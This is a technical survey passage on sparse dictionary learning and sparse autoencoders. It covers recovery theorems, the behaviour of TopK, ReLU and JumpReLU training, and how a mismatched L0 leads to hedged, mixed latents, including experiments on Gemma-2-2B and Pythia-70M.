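Even a perfect search finds the true atoms only if no other dictionary fits the data equally well. Whether another dictionary fits as well depends on which features occur together.

All activations with the same support lie in the subspace spanned by that support's atoms. If two supports share exactly one feature and their combined atoms are linearly independent, their subspaces meet only along that feature's line. With three linearly independent atoms in three dimensions and two active features per input, the supports {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} give three planes, and each pair of planes meets along the direction of one atom. If features 1 and 3 never occur together, only the planes for {1, 2} and {2, 3} remain. These still determine the direction of atom 2, but atom 1 could be replaced by other directions in the {1, 2} plane, and atom 3 by other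 directions in the {2, 3} plane.

Hillar and Sommer, in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that if the spark of the dictionary exceeds 2k, so that no two k-sparse codes give the same activation, then enough k-sparse samples determine the dictionary and the codes up to reordering and rescaling. Any method that reconstructs those samples with k atoms each has therefore found the true features. But in their general theorem, the required number of samples grows with the number of possible supports, which is astronomically large for a dictionary of realistic size. The theorem also gives no method for finding the dictionary.

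*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) proves recovery from far fewer samples, but only for a square, invertible dictionary. With such a dictionary, every row of Z, which lists one feature's coefficients over all inputs, is a linear combination of the rows of X. Given on the order of m log m random sparse samples, the rows of Z are the sparsest such combinations. A series of linear programs can find them if the number of active features per input is at most a constant times √m. This approach fails under superposition because Z has more rows than X, so most rows of Z are not linear combinations of the rows of X.

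Gribonval and Schnass studied minimizing the sum of the absolute coefficients in Z among all pairs of D and Z that reproduce the data exactly. They gave conditions under which the true pair is a local minimum of this sum, which helps only a search that starts close to that pair. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), these conditions make no assumption about how the data arose. For a square, sufficiently incoherent dictionary and random sparse codes, about m log m samples are enough to satisfy them with high probability.

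*Simple, Efficient, and Neural Algorithms for Sparse Coding* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2015) analyses a method for learning dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. The method alternates between coding, done with a single pass of thresholding, and updating the dictionary. The analysis assumes an incoherent dictionary, with m at most a constant multiple of d and k at most on the order of √d / log d. If every starting atom is within about 1/log d of a true one, the error shrinks by a constant factor in each round. In 768 dimensions, √d / log d is about 4, ignoring constants.

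They also showed how to compute a good starting point. If two activations share exactly one feature, and every other activation is weighted by the product of its inner products with those two, the direction in which the weighted data vary most is close to the shared feature's atom.

Dictionary learning can fall short even when the data determine the answer. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, trained a network to classify inputs with 16 sparse features through an 8-dimensional layer, then ran standard dictionary-learning software on the layer's activations. The number of active features, k, was 1, 2 or 3, and the spark condition held in all three cases. With the true map known, L1 decoding recovered the codes almost perfectly at every k. With the dictionary unknown, the MCC between learned and true codes was only about 0.86 in the easiest case, k = 1, where every activation lies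 on one of 16 lines, and it fell notably as k rose.

Nelson and colleagues add two reasons why the classical theory doesn't transfer directly to sparse autoencoders. Little is known about whether the dictionaries that autoencoders learn satisfy the conditions for unique codes. The theorems also describe solutions of the sparse coding problem, which a nearly linear encoder may be unable to find.

### Top-k training as a cheap alternation

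Makhzani and Frey obtained the TopK encoder by stopping an iterative coding method after its first selection of atoms. They also simplified the dictionary update of the classical alternation. Their update fixes only which atoms are selected, so atoms and coefficients can change together, as in K-SVD. The least-squares coefficients are D̂ₛ⁺x, where D̂ₛ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix D̂ₛ of selected atoms. Computing a pseudo-inverse for every input takes a lot of computation, so they replaced it with a gradient step on the encoder's weights, and they replaced the full dictionary update with a gradient step on the atoms.

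For an autoencoder with separate encoder and decoder weights, let e = x − x̂ be the reconstruction error. Training on x then moves each selected latent as follows:

- its atom d̂ᵢ moves by a multiple of ẑᵢe;
- its encoder row moves by a multiple of (d̂ᵢ · e)x.

The atom changes as it would under gradient descent on the classical dictionary update. The change to the encoder row pushes the coefficient towards its least-squares value.

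The resulting method needs only matrix multiplications and sorting, so it scales to millions of latents. However, each latent has the same encoder row for every support that includes it, while the pseudo-inverse differs from one support to the next. The atoms are also trained on whatever support the first pass picked, including its mistakes. Makhzani and Frey expected the mistakes to disappear because training would make the dictionary incoherent, but their argument does not hold in general.

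### What the proofs about autoencoders assume

Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, analysed a ReLU autoencoder with tied weights and nonnegative codes. Each latent subtracts an offset, set in advance, of 2k(δ + μ) times the average coefficient, about twice the largest interference one would expect. If δ and μ are small enough, the ReLU layer finds the exact support with high probability.

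They also proved that the average gradient is very small throughout a neighbourhood of the true dictionary. The true atoms are therefore almost a stationary point, but this doesn't prove that training moves towards them, because the gradient is tiny everywhere nearby. The theorem requires a coherence below about 1/k². The random directions in the earlier example with 768 dimensions had a coherence of 0.21, which would allow only 2 active features. In their simulations, between one and about two features were active per input.

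Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2019), in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models*, proved that gradient descent does move towards the truth from a nearby start. The case of one active feature at strength 1, without noise, shows why. Let w be the learned atom, d the true one and λ = w · d. The latent fires with coefficient λ and the reconstruction is λw. For a hard threshold with no offset, the average gradient is proportional to

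λ²w − λd.

A descent step subtracts some of w and adds some of d, and rescaling to length 1 leaves the atom closer to d.

The conditions are stricter when several features are active at once. The weights are tied, the atoms start within about 1/log d of the true ones, and every step uses infinitely many fresh samples. For nonnegative codes, k can be at most on the order of log² d, which Nguyen and colleagues call rather restrictive. Under these conditions, the total squared error of the atoms falls by more than half at each step until it reaches a floor of order k³/m.

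The selection rule in this result is either a hard threshold or a ReLU whose offset shrinks during training. The ReLU needs a strongly negative offset early on, when inaccurate atoms cause extra interference, but the same offset later distorts the coefficients and keeps the learned atoms away from the true ones. Nguyen and colleagues found no fixed offset for which their proof works.

The hard-threshold result extends to TopK if every input has exactly k active features and the threshold separates them from the rest. TopK then selects the same latents and passes on the same scores, so the two autoencoders have the same gradients. The extension fails if the number of active features varies between inputs.

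The need for a nearby start also shows up in experiments. Nguyen and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with 10 latents on 10 clusters of points in 784 dimensions, an easy problem with no superposition. They started the weights near the true cluster centres, from the data's principal components, or at random. The reconstruction loss fell to a low level from all three starts when the noise was small, but only the weights that started near the true centres recovered them.

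Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied which weights minimise the loss, regardless of where training starts. Their autoencoder has tied weights, a ReLU, no offsets and no sparsity penalty. They argue that if the superposed features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true directions minimise the loss. Even with these directions, the codes are wrong when several features are active:

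| Arrangement | True strengths | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone on an axis, features 2 and 3 opposite each other | (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.2, 0) |
| Three features at 120 degrees | (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 0, 0) |

Cui and colleagues call these effects feature shrinking and feature vanishing. Part of the loss would happen with any decoder. In the first row, the opposite features partly cancel, so strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 give the same activation as feature 2 alone at 0.2. In the second row, strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would give the same activation as the true strengths. A sparse decoder would return those values, which are also wrong but keep feature 2, while the single pass loses it.

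They prove full recovery only in the limit where features are almost never active, so nearly every nonzero input has a single active feature. If no two features overlap positively, interference on such an input is never positive, and ReLU removes it. This condition rules out heavy superposition, since at most 2d nonzero vectors in d dimensions can avoid positive overlaps. In 768 dimensions, the maximum is 1,536 features. The pentagon already violates the condition because it has five features in two dimensions.

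Cui and colleagues also state that, in this limit, the true dictionary is the only optimum if there is one latent per feature. A ReLU autoencoder without a penalty provides a counterexample. If four features point in both directions along two perpendicular axes, four latents turned by 45 degrees from them still reconstruct every vector in the plane exactly. For the input (1, 0), two of these latents fire at 0.71 each. Top-1 selection would exclude this solution, because a single turned latent would lose half of that input's squared length.

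Their proofs use ReLU, and they remark that TopK and JumpReLU behave similarly. This holds for top-1, because when only one feature is active, it always has the highest score. A larger k would also let through the inactive features that have the largest positive overlaps with it.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* describes a related result by Tang and colleagues (2025), who replace the loss with an approximation valid for sufficiently sparse data and show that only the true features minimise it.

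| Proof | Selection rule | Start | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rangamani and colleagues | ReLU with a preset offset | Near the truth | Correct support, and an average gradient close to zero |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Hard threshold, or ReLU with a shrinking offset | Near the truth | Gradient descent approaches the true atoms |
| Cui and colleagues | ReLU with no offset or penalty | Not relevant | The true atoms are optimal when features are almost never active |

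### Replacing the encoder and keeping the atoms

A trained autoencoder may give poor codes because its atoms are wrong, its encoder is too weak, or both. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two causes using synthetic data in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*.

Each input has k active features with strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a random matrix maps them to an activation without noise. Whenever feature 1 is active in the training data, the other active features come from the first half of the feature list. In the held-out data, feature 1 is always active and the others come from the second half, so familiar features appear in new combinations. A classifier trained on the codes predicts whether the strength of feature 1 is above 0.5.

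The study uses FISTA to infer the code for each input separately. FISTA minimises the squared error plus an L1 penalty by repeating a gradient step and soft thresholding, with momentum to speed it up. Running it with the true dictionary shows what is achievable. DL-FISTA learns its own dictionary by the classical method of alternating between coding and dictionary updates, with FISTA as the coding step. The autoencoders use ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK or matching pursuit. The MCC compares codes instead of atoms, as in the study by O'Neill and colleagues.

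Barin-Pacela and colleagues first varied the number of dimensions, with 50 to 200 features and 3 to 10 active. With k of m features active, FISTA with the true dictionary jumped to near-perfect recovery at about 2k ln(m/k) dimensions, which is 46 for 10 active features out of 100. The autoencoders also improved with more dimensions, but levelled off at an MCC between 0.2 and 0.5.

They then removed the encoder from each trained autoencoder and ran FISTA on its frozen dictionary. The MCC stayed at roughly 0.15 to 0.4, about the same as with the encoder, though it should have risen to the level of the true dictionary if the encoder had been the only problem. DL-FISTA reached 0.75 to 0.95. Starting FISTA from the autoencoder's code gave the same result. Changing the penalty helped only modestly. With 5,000 features, the best setting raised the MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some autoencoders,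 compared with about 0.95 for the true dictionary. Most of the learned atoms pointed in the wrong directions, and correcting their lengths made no difference.

From this they conclude that learning the dictionary is the main obstacle and that inference matters less. The TopK results at small scale don't fit that conclusion, because TopK learned good atoms but its encoder was weak. With 100 features, its atoms had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on this dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 on the held-out combinations. In a related experiment at this size, TopK's own codes scored only 0.35 to 0.45 on ordinary inputs.

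The earlier normal estimate for one pass of top-k supports this reading. With 10 active features out of 100, 47 dimensions and strengths between 0 and 1, top-10 on the true dictionary would get about 5 or 6 of its 10 picks right. The TopK autoencoder's measured precision was 0.49, so better atoms could have improved its support only slightly.

With 5,000 features, the atoms were clearly the problem. TopK's precision fell to 0.03, or about one correct pick in every three inputs, although the same estimate for the true dictionary is still about half. Refitting the coefficients on the chosen support made the codes worse. The paper is inconsistent about the atoms' average cosine, which is 0.2 to 0.35 at this size in the text but above 0.9 for TopK at every size in one figure caption.

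The ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders had the more basic problem of being hardly sparse. With 100 features they activated about 90% of their latents, and with 5,000 features the ReLU autoencoder activated about 120 latents and the JumpReLU autoencoder about 300, when only 10 features were active. A loss with so little pressure towards sparsity barely favours the true directions, so these runs are weak evidence of how such autoencoders would do at the correct L0.

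### Where classical learning also fails

DL-FISTA did not scale either. Its MCC fell to about 0.3 with 10,000 features, and with 5,000 its atoms had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones. FISTA with the true dictionary kept an MCC of 0.95 or above on ordinary inputs at every size, so the inputs contained enough information to recover the features.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of dictionary learning at scale, but a shortage of data may explain much of it. The experiments that varied the number of features always used 5,000 training activations. With 10 active features per input, each feature appears about 500 times if there are 100 features, but only 10 times if there are 5,000. In a separate experiment with 100 features, DL-FISTA reached an MCC of about 0.5 from 100 activations (10 appearances per feature) and 0.98 from 1,000 (100 appearances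 per feature). Classical learning also worked well in the 5,000-activation experiments up to 500 features, the point at which each feature appears about 100 times.

At 5,000 features and above, the training objective doesn't favour the true dictionary. A dictionary with at least as many atoms as there are training activations can use the activations themselves as atoms, each scaled to length 1. Every input then needs only one active atom, and its coefficient is the length of the input. That length is never more than the sum of the true coefficients for unit-length atoms, so the memorised dictionary does at least as well as the true one on both the error and the L1 penalty. A fair test of classical learning at this size would need many more activations.

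A shortage of data cannot explain the autoencoders' results with 100 features, because going from 100 to 100,000 activations barely improved ReLU and TopK, and JumpReLU's MCC fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. Scale alone does not prevent recovery either, since TopK recovered nearly all of the equally common features in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment.

With DL-FISTA's codes, the classifier was only slightly less accurate on held-out combinations than on familiar ones, even where the dictionary was poor. The drop was much larger with the autoencoders' codes. With up to 500 features, the classifier got about 92% of held-out inputs right using DL-FISTA's codes, while a linear classifier on the raw activations got 83%. The autoencoders' codes gave no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size.

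A more powerful encoder did not solve the problem of new feature combinations. In a toy case with three features in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to the encoder. The autoencoder then reconstructed the features almost perfectly on the two pairs seen in training. On the third pair, it represented every input with feature pairs from training. The amortisation gap theorem concerns simple encoders, but this larger encoder failed because it had not learned to handle the new pair.

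### Probing on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured how useful the codes are for classifying text, using activations from two real models. These were Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, a small open model with 512-dimensional activations in the layer they used. For each of eight datasets, including job biographies, product reviews and news articles, they trained a simple classifier, or probe, on DL-FISTA codes, on autoencoder codes and on the raw activations.

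| Model | Latents | DL-FISTA | Autoencoder | Raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 4 | 2,048 | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Gemma-2-2B, DL-FISTA beat the TopK autoencoder on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and beat raw activations on six. The margins over raw activations are tiny. On Pythia-70M, the margin is 0.17 points, which is fewer than two answers per test set of 1,000 texts. The experiment still shows that per-sample inference is practical with 16,384 latents.

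These scores do not measure whether the atoms are true features. None of the datasets holds out known combinations of concepts, so none provides the kind of test that the autoencoders failed on synthetic data. A probe can also score well even when recovery is poor. With 10,000 synthetic features, a supervised linear readout separated inputs by the strength of feature 1 with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.93, although its MCC over all the features was 0.07.

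## What happens when k does not match the data

Korznikov and colleagues' TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the equally common features when its L0 and the true L0 were both 20. The true L0 of a language model's activations is unknown, so researchers have to choose k without it. They usually treat the choice as a tradeoff between better reconstruction with more active latents and easier interpretation with fewer, and assume that no value of k is more correct than another.

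In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that a sparse autoencoder with the wrong L0 learns the wrong dictionary. The features in their synthetic data are perpendicular, so they do not interfere with each other, and one pass of top-k finds the right features if the dictionary and k are both right. Any failure must therefore come from k and the way features occur together.

### A k that is slightly too small

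Their smallest experiment has five features, with an average of two active per input. They set k to 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because its k is an average. The trained latents mixed correlated features even when training started from the true dictionary, so poor initialization can't explain the mixing.

An example with two features shows why. Suppose their directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each has strength 1 when active. Both are active on 10% of inputs, each is active alone on 5%, and neither is active on the other 80%. If they were independent and just as frequent, both would be active on only about 2% of inputs. The autoencoder has two latents, no offset, and k = 1, so it can use only one latent per input.

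The true dictionary reconstructs inputs with one active feature exactly. On (1, 1) it has to drop one of the two features, which gives a squared error of 1. Its average error is therefore 0.10.

Now tilt the first atom towards feature 2 by an angle θ, so that it becomes (cos θ, sin θ). Its score on (1, 1) is cos θ + sin θ, which beats the second atom's score of 1, and the error on that input falls to 1 − sin 2θ. The error on (1, 0) rises from zero to sin²θ. The second atom still handles (0, 1) exactly. The average error is

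0.10 (1 − sin 2θ) + 0.05 sin²θ.

For small θ, the first term falls by about 0.20θ, while the second rises by 0.05θ². Any small tilt therefore lowers the error, so the true dictionary is not a local minimum. The error is lowest at tan 2θ = 4, where θ is 38 degrees and the atom is (0.79, 0.62). The average error there is 0.022, less than a quarter of the true dictionary's.

In this tiny example, tilting would pay even if the features were independent, because a single latent has to cover inputs with two active features. Correlation matters more when an autoencoder has an offset b, which can absorb the average contribution of the features it drops. Suppose latent 1 fires exactly when feature 1 is active, and feature 2 never gets a place in the code. The atom with the lowest error is then feature 1's direction plus β times feature 2's, where

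β = P(feature 2 active, given feature 1 active) − P(feature 2 active, given feature 1 inactive).

With the frequencies above, β is 0.67 − 0.06 = 0.61. It is zero for independent features and negative for features that occur together less often than they would by chance. When β is negative, the atom for feature 1 includes some of feature 2 with the opposite sign.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this mixing of correlated features "hedging". Hedging also occurs when a dictionary has too few latents, but here there are enough latents and only k is too small.

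### Fifty features with eleven active

Their larger experiment has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them. The most common feature is active on about a third of inputs and the rarest on 5%. Strengths are close to 1, and the true L0 is 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 50 latents and three values of k:

- At k = 11, the autoencoder learned all 50 features exactly.
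- At k = 5, every latent was a mixture, and those for the most common features were the worst.
- At k = 18, some latents were mixtures, but many still matched a true feature.

They then took the correct autoencoder from k = 11, lowered its k to 5 without retraining, and compared it with the one trained at k = 5. The true dictionary had a mean squared error of 4.88, and the wrong one had 2.73. The true dictionary has to drop about 6 of the 11 active features on each input, which should give an error of about 4.8 if it drops the weakest ones. The wrong dictionary's error is 44% lower because it puts some of each dropped feature into the atoms of features that tend to occur with it.

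The usual way to compare sparse autoencoders, which is to plot reconstruction quality against L0 and prefer the method with the better curve, can favor an incorrect dictionary over the correct one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drew this plot for autoencoders trained on synthetic data and for the true dictionary. Below an L0 of 11, the trained autoencoders scored higher. At an L0 of 1 or 2, they explained more than twice as much variance as the true dictionary, although their atoms bore little resemblance to any feature.

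Comparisons of TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU on real models rely partly on plots of reconstruction against L0. If the L0 values in these plots are below the true L0, a better curve may reflect better hedging.

### A k that is too large

Too large a k removes the pressure towards the true dictionary without adding pressure towards a wrong one. The earlier pair of wrong atoms, each 37 degrees from the nearest feature, can reconstruct even the input (1, 0) exactly, as 2.86 times the first atom plus 2.14 times the second. With k = 2, both the true and the wrong dictionary have zero error, and training can end at either.

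A related post, *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, compares the effects of setting k too small and too large, using 20 perpendicular features with a true L0 of about 5. One of them, feature 0, is positively correlated with all the others. At k = 4, the autoencoder mixed feature 0 into the other latents and had an error of 0.42, lower than the 0.53 of the true dictionary cut to k = 4. At k = 6, some latents were slightly wrong, and at k = 8 most were badly wrong, but feature 0 was not systematically mixed into the others. In a single training run that lowered k from 10 to 2, the latents for rare features were the worst while k was too large, and those for common features became inaccurate once k was too small.

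Whether k starts above or below the correct value also affects what the autoencoder learns. With the 50-feature data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed k gradually to the correct value of 11 and held it there for the last sixth of training. The autoencoder learned the correct features when k started at 20, but still had many incorrect latents at the end when k started at 2. They suggest that hedged latents are in a local minimum that is hard to escape, whereas the mistakes made at a large k are easier to undo. Makhzani and Frey reduced k during training to keep latents from dying, and this result gives a second reason to start with a large k and reduce it.

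The post also tested a remedy for a researcher who does not know the true L0. The autoencoder is trained on a weighted sum of two reconstruction losses, one computed with a small k and the other with a large k. With a coefficient of 20, it recovered all the true features, but a smaller coefficient left some hedging. The researcher still has to choose two values of k and a coefficient, and the test covered only this small dataset.

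### Large k with spare latents

In these experiments the number of latents equals the number of features. Researchers can't ensure this match for a language model, and a large k does more harm when the dictionary is too wide for its data.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network of the kind studied by Elhage and colleagues to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions. Each feature was active on 5% of inputs, and some mattered more to the loss than others. The network represented 22 features well and dropped the other 10. Bal then trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the network's activations, using either an L1 penalty or TopK, with three random seeds per setting. A feature counted as recovered if some atom had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

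| Autoencoder | Average L0 | Reconstruction error | Share of 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |
| L1, strongest penalty | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 0.77 |
| L1, second strongest | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 0.27 |
| L1, third strongest | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 0.23 |
| L1, weakest penalty | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 0.15 |

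On average, about 1.1 of the 22 represented features are active on an input (22 × 0.05), so every L0 in the table is too high. TopK at k = 4 recovered every feature with nearly four times the true L0. At larger k, recovery fell as reconstruction improved, and the TopK autoencoder with the lowest error recovered the fewest features.

The number of dimensions helps to explain the drop. If the atoms point in enough different directions, a nonnegative combination of at most eight of them can produce any vector in eight dimensions. From k = 8 upwards, a good reconstruction therefore hardly depends on which directions the dictionary contains. A one-pass encoder can't always find the right combination, but training can bring it close. At k = 4, a good reconstruction still requires atoms that fit the data. In the 50-feature experiment, 18 atoms span only a small part of a 100-dimensional space, which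 may be one reason many latents stayed correct.

Spare latents also give an autoencoder more ways to go wrong. With exactly one latent per feature, an autoencoder that splits a feature between two atoms has too few latents left to give every other feature its own. With 128 latents for 22 features, it can split all of them. The atoms (0.87, 0.5) and (0.87, −0.5), for example, add up to 1.73 times the direction (1, 0), though each is 30 degrees away from it. A large k does not penalise this splitting. A small k does, but it also favours latents that represent combinations of features. In a comment on the post about 20 features, its author reports that autoencoders with too many latents learned a "red triangle" latent alongside "red" and "triangle", duplicated existing latents or left the spare ones dead.

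The figure for k = 13 is no better than chance. Among 128 random directions in eight dimensions, the probability that at least one has an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with a given feature is about 11%.

Recovery at a large k is also unstable. When Bal later repeated the experiment with fully deterministic training, the autoencoder recovered 18 of the 22 features at k = 13 and again recovered all 22 at k = 4. Bal explains that this procedure converges to different weights, but the three original seeds differed from one another far less than from the new result at k = 13. Recovery at a large k seems to depend on details of training that the study does not identify.

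Even a perfect score at k = 4 overstates recovery. The network stored some features as pairs of opposite directions, and the autoencoder learned one latent for both members of a pair. Absolute cosine similarity counts both features as recovered, but the latent can fire for only one of them because its coefficient cannot be negative. In the repeat, two of the 22 features had a matched latent that never fired when the feature was active alone.

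### The decoder projection score

Finding the right k for a language model requires a measure that can be computed without knowing the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso base one on the observation that an atom containing several features overlaps with more inputs than it should. In the two-feature example, an input with only feature 2 active has an inner product of 0 with the true atom for feature 1, but 0.62 with the tilted one.

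Their decoder projection score measures this in three steps:

1. Take a batch of B activations, subtract the decoder's offset b from each, and compute the inner product of every activation with every atom.
2. Pool all these values and sort them from largest to smallest.
3. Pick a number n well above any plausible L0, and read off the value at position n × B.

The score is roughly the nth largest projection on a typical input. If the dictionary is correct and its atoms are perpendicular, every projection beyond the active features is zero, so the score is low. If the atoms are mixtures of features, inputs project onto many atoms whose latents should be inactive, so the score is higher.

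On the 50-feature data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso computed the score for autoencoders with L0 values from 2 to 25. The score was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both values of n they plotted. It rose steeply below 11 and was almost flat just above it.

Superposition complicates the score because even the true atoms then have nonzero projections on many inputs. Its lowest value is no longer zero, and the method works only if mixing adds to the existing interference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms, which was lowest at 11 too.

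### Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B

They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with about 32,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with L0 values from 10 to 2,500. The decoder projection score was lowest at an L0 of about 200 to 250 for every n they used.

They separately trained simple classifiers on a few latents at a time for more than 100 text classification tasks. Dictionaries score higher on this test, called sparse probing, when single latents track concepts that people recognise. Scores were also highest at an L0 of about 200 to 250, whether each classifier used one latent or 16.

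On layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 7 of Llama-3.2-1B, probing worked best at an L0 of about 200. On Llama, the score had a clear minimum there, as in the synthetic data. On Gemma, it fell steeply as L0 rose to about 200 and then stayed nearly flat, with its lowest point somewhere in the flat stretch. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore look for the point where the steep drop ends instead of the minimum.

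Most public autoencoders have a lower L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that most autoencoders on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing their latents, have a listed L0 below 100. The autoencoders in Qwen-Scope and Gemma Scope 2 have an L0 of at most 150. If the result on Gemma-2-2B holds for these autoencoders, many of their latents are probably hedged.

An L0 of 200 is also too high for one pass of top-k to select features without many errors. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304-dimensional activations. If its features were 32,768 random directions of equal strength, with 200 active, then by the normal estimate used earlier, top-200 on the true dictionary would find about 140 of the active features. The L0 that gives the best dictionary may therefore produce many mistakes in the code for any single input.

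Probing results reflect the quality of the atoms more than the accuracy of when latents fire. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 autoencoders on the synthetic benchmark with 16,384 features and compared their probing accuracy with their true quality. When classifiers used one or four latents to detect a single feature, their accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.76 with the MCC but only 0.31 to 0.46 with F1. A classifier can set its own threshold, so a latent that fires too often reduces its accuracy only slightly. For most designs, the MCC stayed high as L0 grew, while F1 fell once L0 passed its best value. A researcher who needs accurate detectors may therefore want a lower L0 than probing suggests.

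### Why JumpReLU depends less on the target

At low L0, JumpReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B had equally high projection scores and did equally badly on probing. At high L0, JumpReLU did much better on probing, and its projection score hardly rose.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that JumpReLU thresholds tend to "stick" near the correct value for each latent, as they saw in synthetic data. This may be because a threshold moves only when some scores fall close to it. If a latent matches a true feature, its scores cluster near zero and around the feature's usual strength, with few in between. A threshold in that gap gets almost no gradient, so a modest change in the sparsity penalty leaves it in place. BatchTopK keeps n × k latents in every batch, so raising k always lowers the cutoff and lets in weaker scores.

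The learned weights partly fit this explanation. As L0 rose, the global threshold of the BatchTopK autoencoders fell, while the average JumpReLU threshold rose and the thresholds of different latents spread further apart. The rise in the JumpReLU threshold may only compensate for a parallel rise in the encoder's biases. This protection applies only when L0 is too high, since a strong enough penalty still forces a JumpReLU autoencoder below the true L0, where it hedges like the other autoencoders.

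### Latents that need different budgets

A single best L0 may not exist for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted all the projections for BatchTopK autoencoders with L0 values of 10, 200, 750 and 2,000. At 10 and 2,000 the projections spread widely around zero, which suggests mixing. The spread was much narrower at 200 and narrower still at 750, but at 750 a second group of unusually large projections appeared. They interpret this to mean that some latents had become cleaner at 750 while others had become more mixed, so k was too small for some latents and too large for others. BatchTopK can't correct this because it uses the same cutoff for every latent.

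The right L0 also depends on the width of the dictionary. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark the true L0 is 34, but they recommend autoencoders with 4,096 latents for its 16,384 features. Even a perfect autoencoder of that width could represent only some of the features active on an input, so it would need fewer than 34 active latents. They used an L0 of 25 in later tests as a good setting for most designs. The figure of 200 for Gemma-2-2B likewise applies to a particular layer, training text and width, and is not a count of the features in the model.

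The score has weaknesses of its own:

- It is reliably high when L0 is much too low but not always high when L0 is much too high, so it is better at ruling out small values than at choosing among large ones.
- It worked best on language models when n was about half the number of latents. At that n, the score is the median of all the projections. Projections spread evenly around zero would have a median of zero however widely they spread, so the score could miss some mixing.
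- It requires a series of autoencoders trained at different L0 values, which is expensive. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso covered only three layers in two small models.

*Sparse but Wrong* presented a method to determine the correct L0 in its 2025 version, but its claim was more cautious by the time it was published in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. The abstract of the published version describes "a proxy metric that can help guide the search".

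### Rare latents at a larger k

Setting k too high can make rare latents fire less consistently. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 with three widths and three values of k, and measured how often a latent that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. For rare latents, which fire on 0.5 to 5% of activations, this probability fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at k = 64 and 0.497 at k = 128. Width made almost no difference. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so choosing k by reconstruction alone would favour a larger k.

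The cause is near-ties at the cutoff, where a small change in wording can swap one latent for another. Huang and colleagues found that the last selected score and the first rejected one differed by less than 0.01 on 10% of inputs at k = 32 and on 54% at k = 128. In one autoencoder, the active latents nearest the cutoff dropped out under paraphrase 94% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6% of the time. A training objective that keeps latents ranked above their closest competitors raised the stability of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points, with little change in reconstruction.

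This is compatible with the finding that most autoencoders use too small a k. GPT-2's activations have a third as many dimensions as Gemma-2-2B's, so its best L0 may be well below 200, and k = 128 may already be too large. The paraphrase test would also not detect a latent that is stable but mixes several features. Some rare latents may track the wording itself, and a paraphrase should switch those off.

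### Setting k automatically

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to find the right L0 within a single training run. Every 100 steps, their procedure changes L0 slightly, measures the effect on the projection score, and moves L0 in the direction that lowers the score. It starts from a high L0, because dropping too low even briefly can permanently damage the dictionary. It also has a small bias towards lower values, which keeps L0 moving down through the range above the true L0 where the score is flat. The procedure worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models, because the score reacts to a change in L0 only after many steps and the search easily overshoots.

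Another approach avoids choosing k by using the length of the activation. If the atoms are nearly perpendicular, the squared length of x is close to the sum of the squared coefficients. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) therefore proposes top-AFA, which selects enough latents for the code's length to match that of the activation. In its experiments on GPT-2, top-AFA matched or outperformed TopK and BatchTopK. *ClasSAE* (2026) compared several designs at a target L0 of about 380, but top-AFA's L0 was about 1,184. The true L0 is unknown, so the comparison can't show which number is closer to it.

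Matching lengths can't detect hedging. On the input (1, 1) in the two-feature example, the tilted atom's score is 1.40 and the activation's length is 1.41, so one latent almost satisfies the rule even though two features are active.

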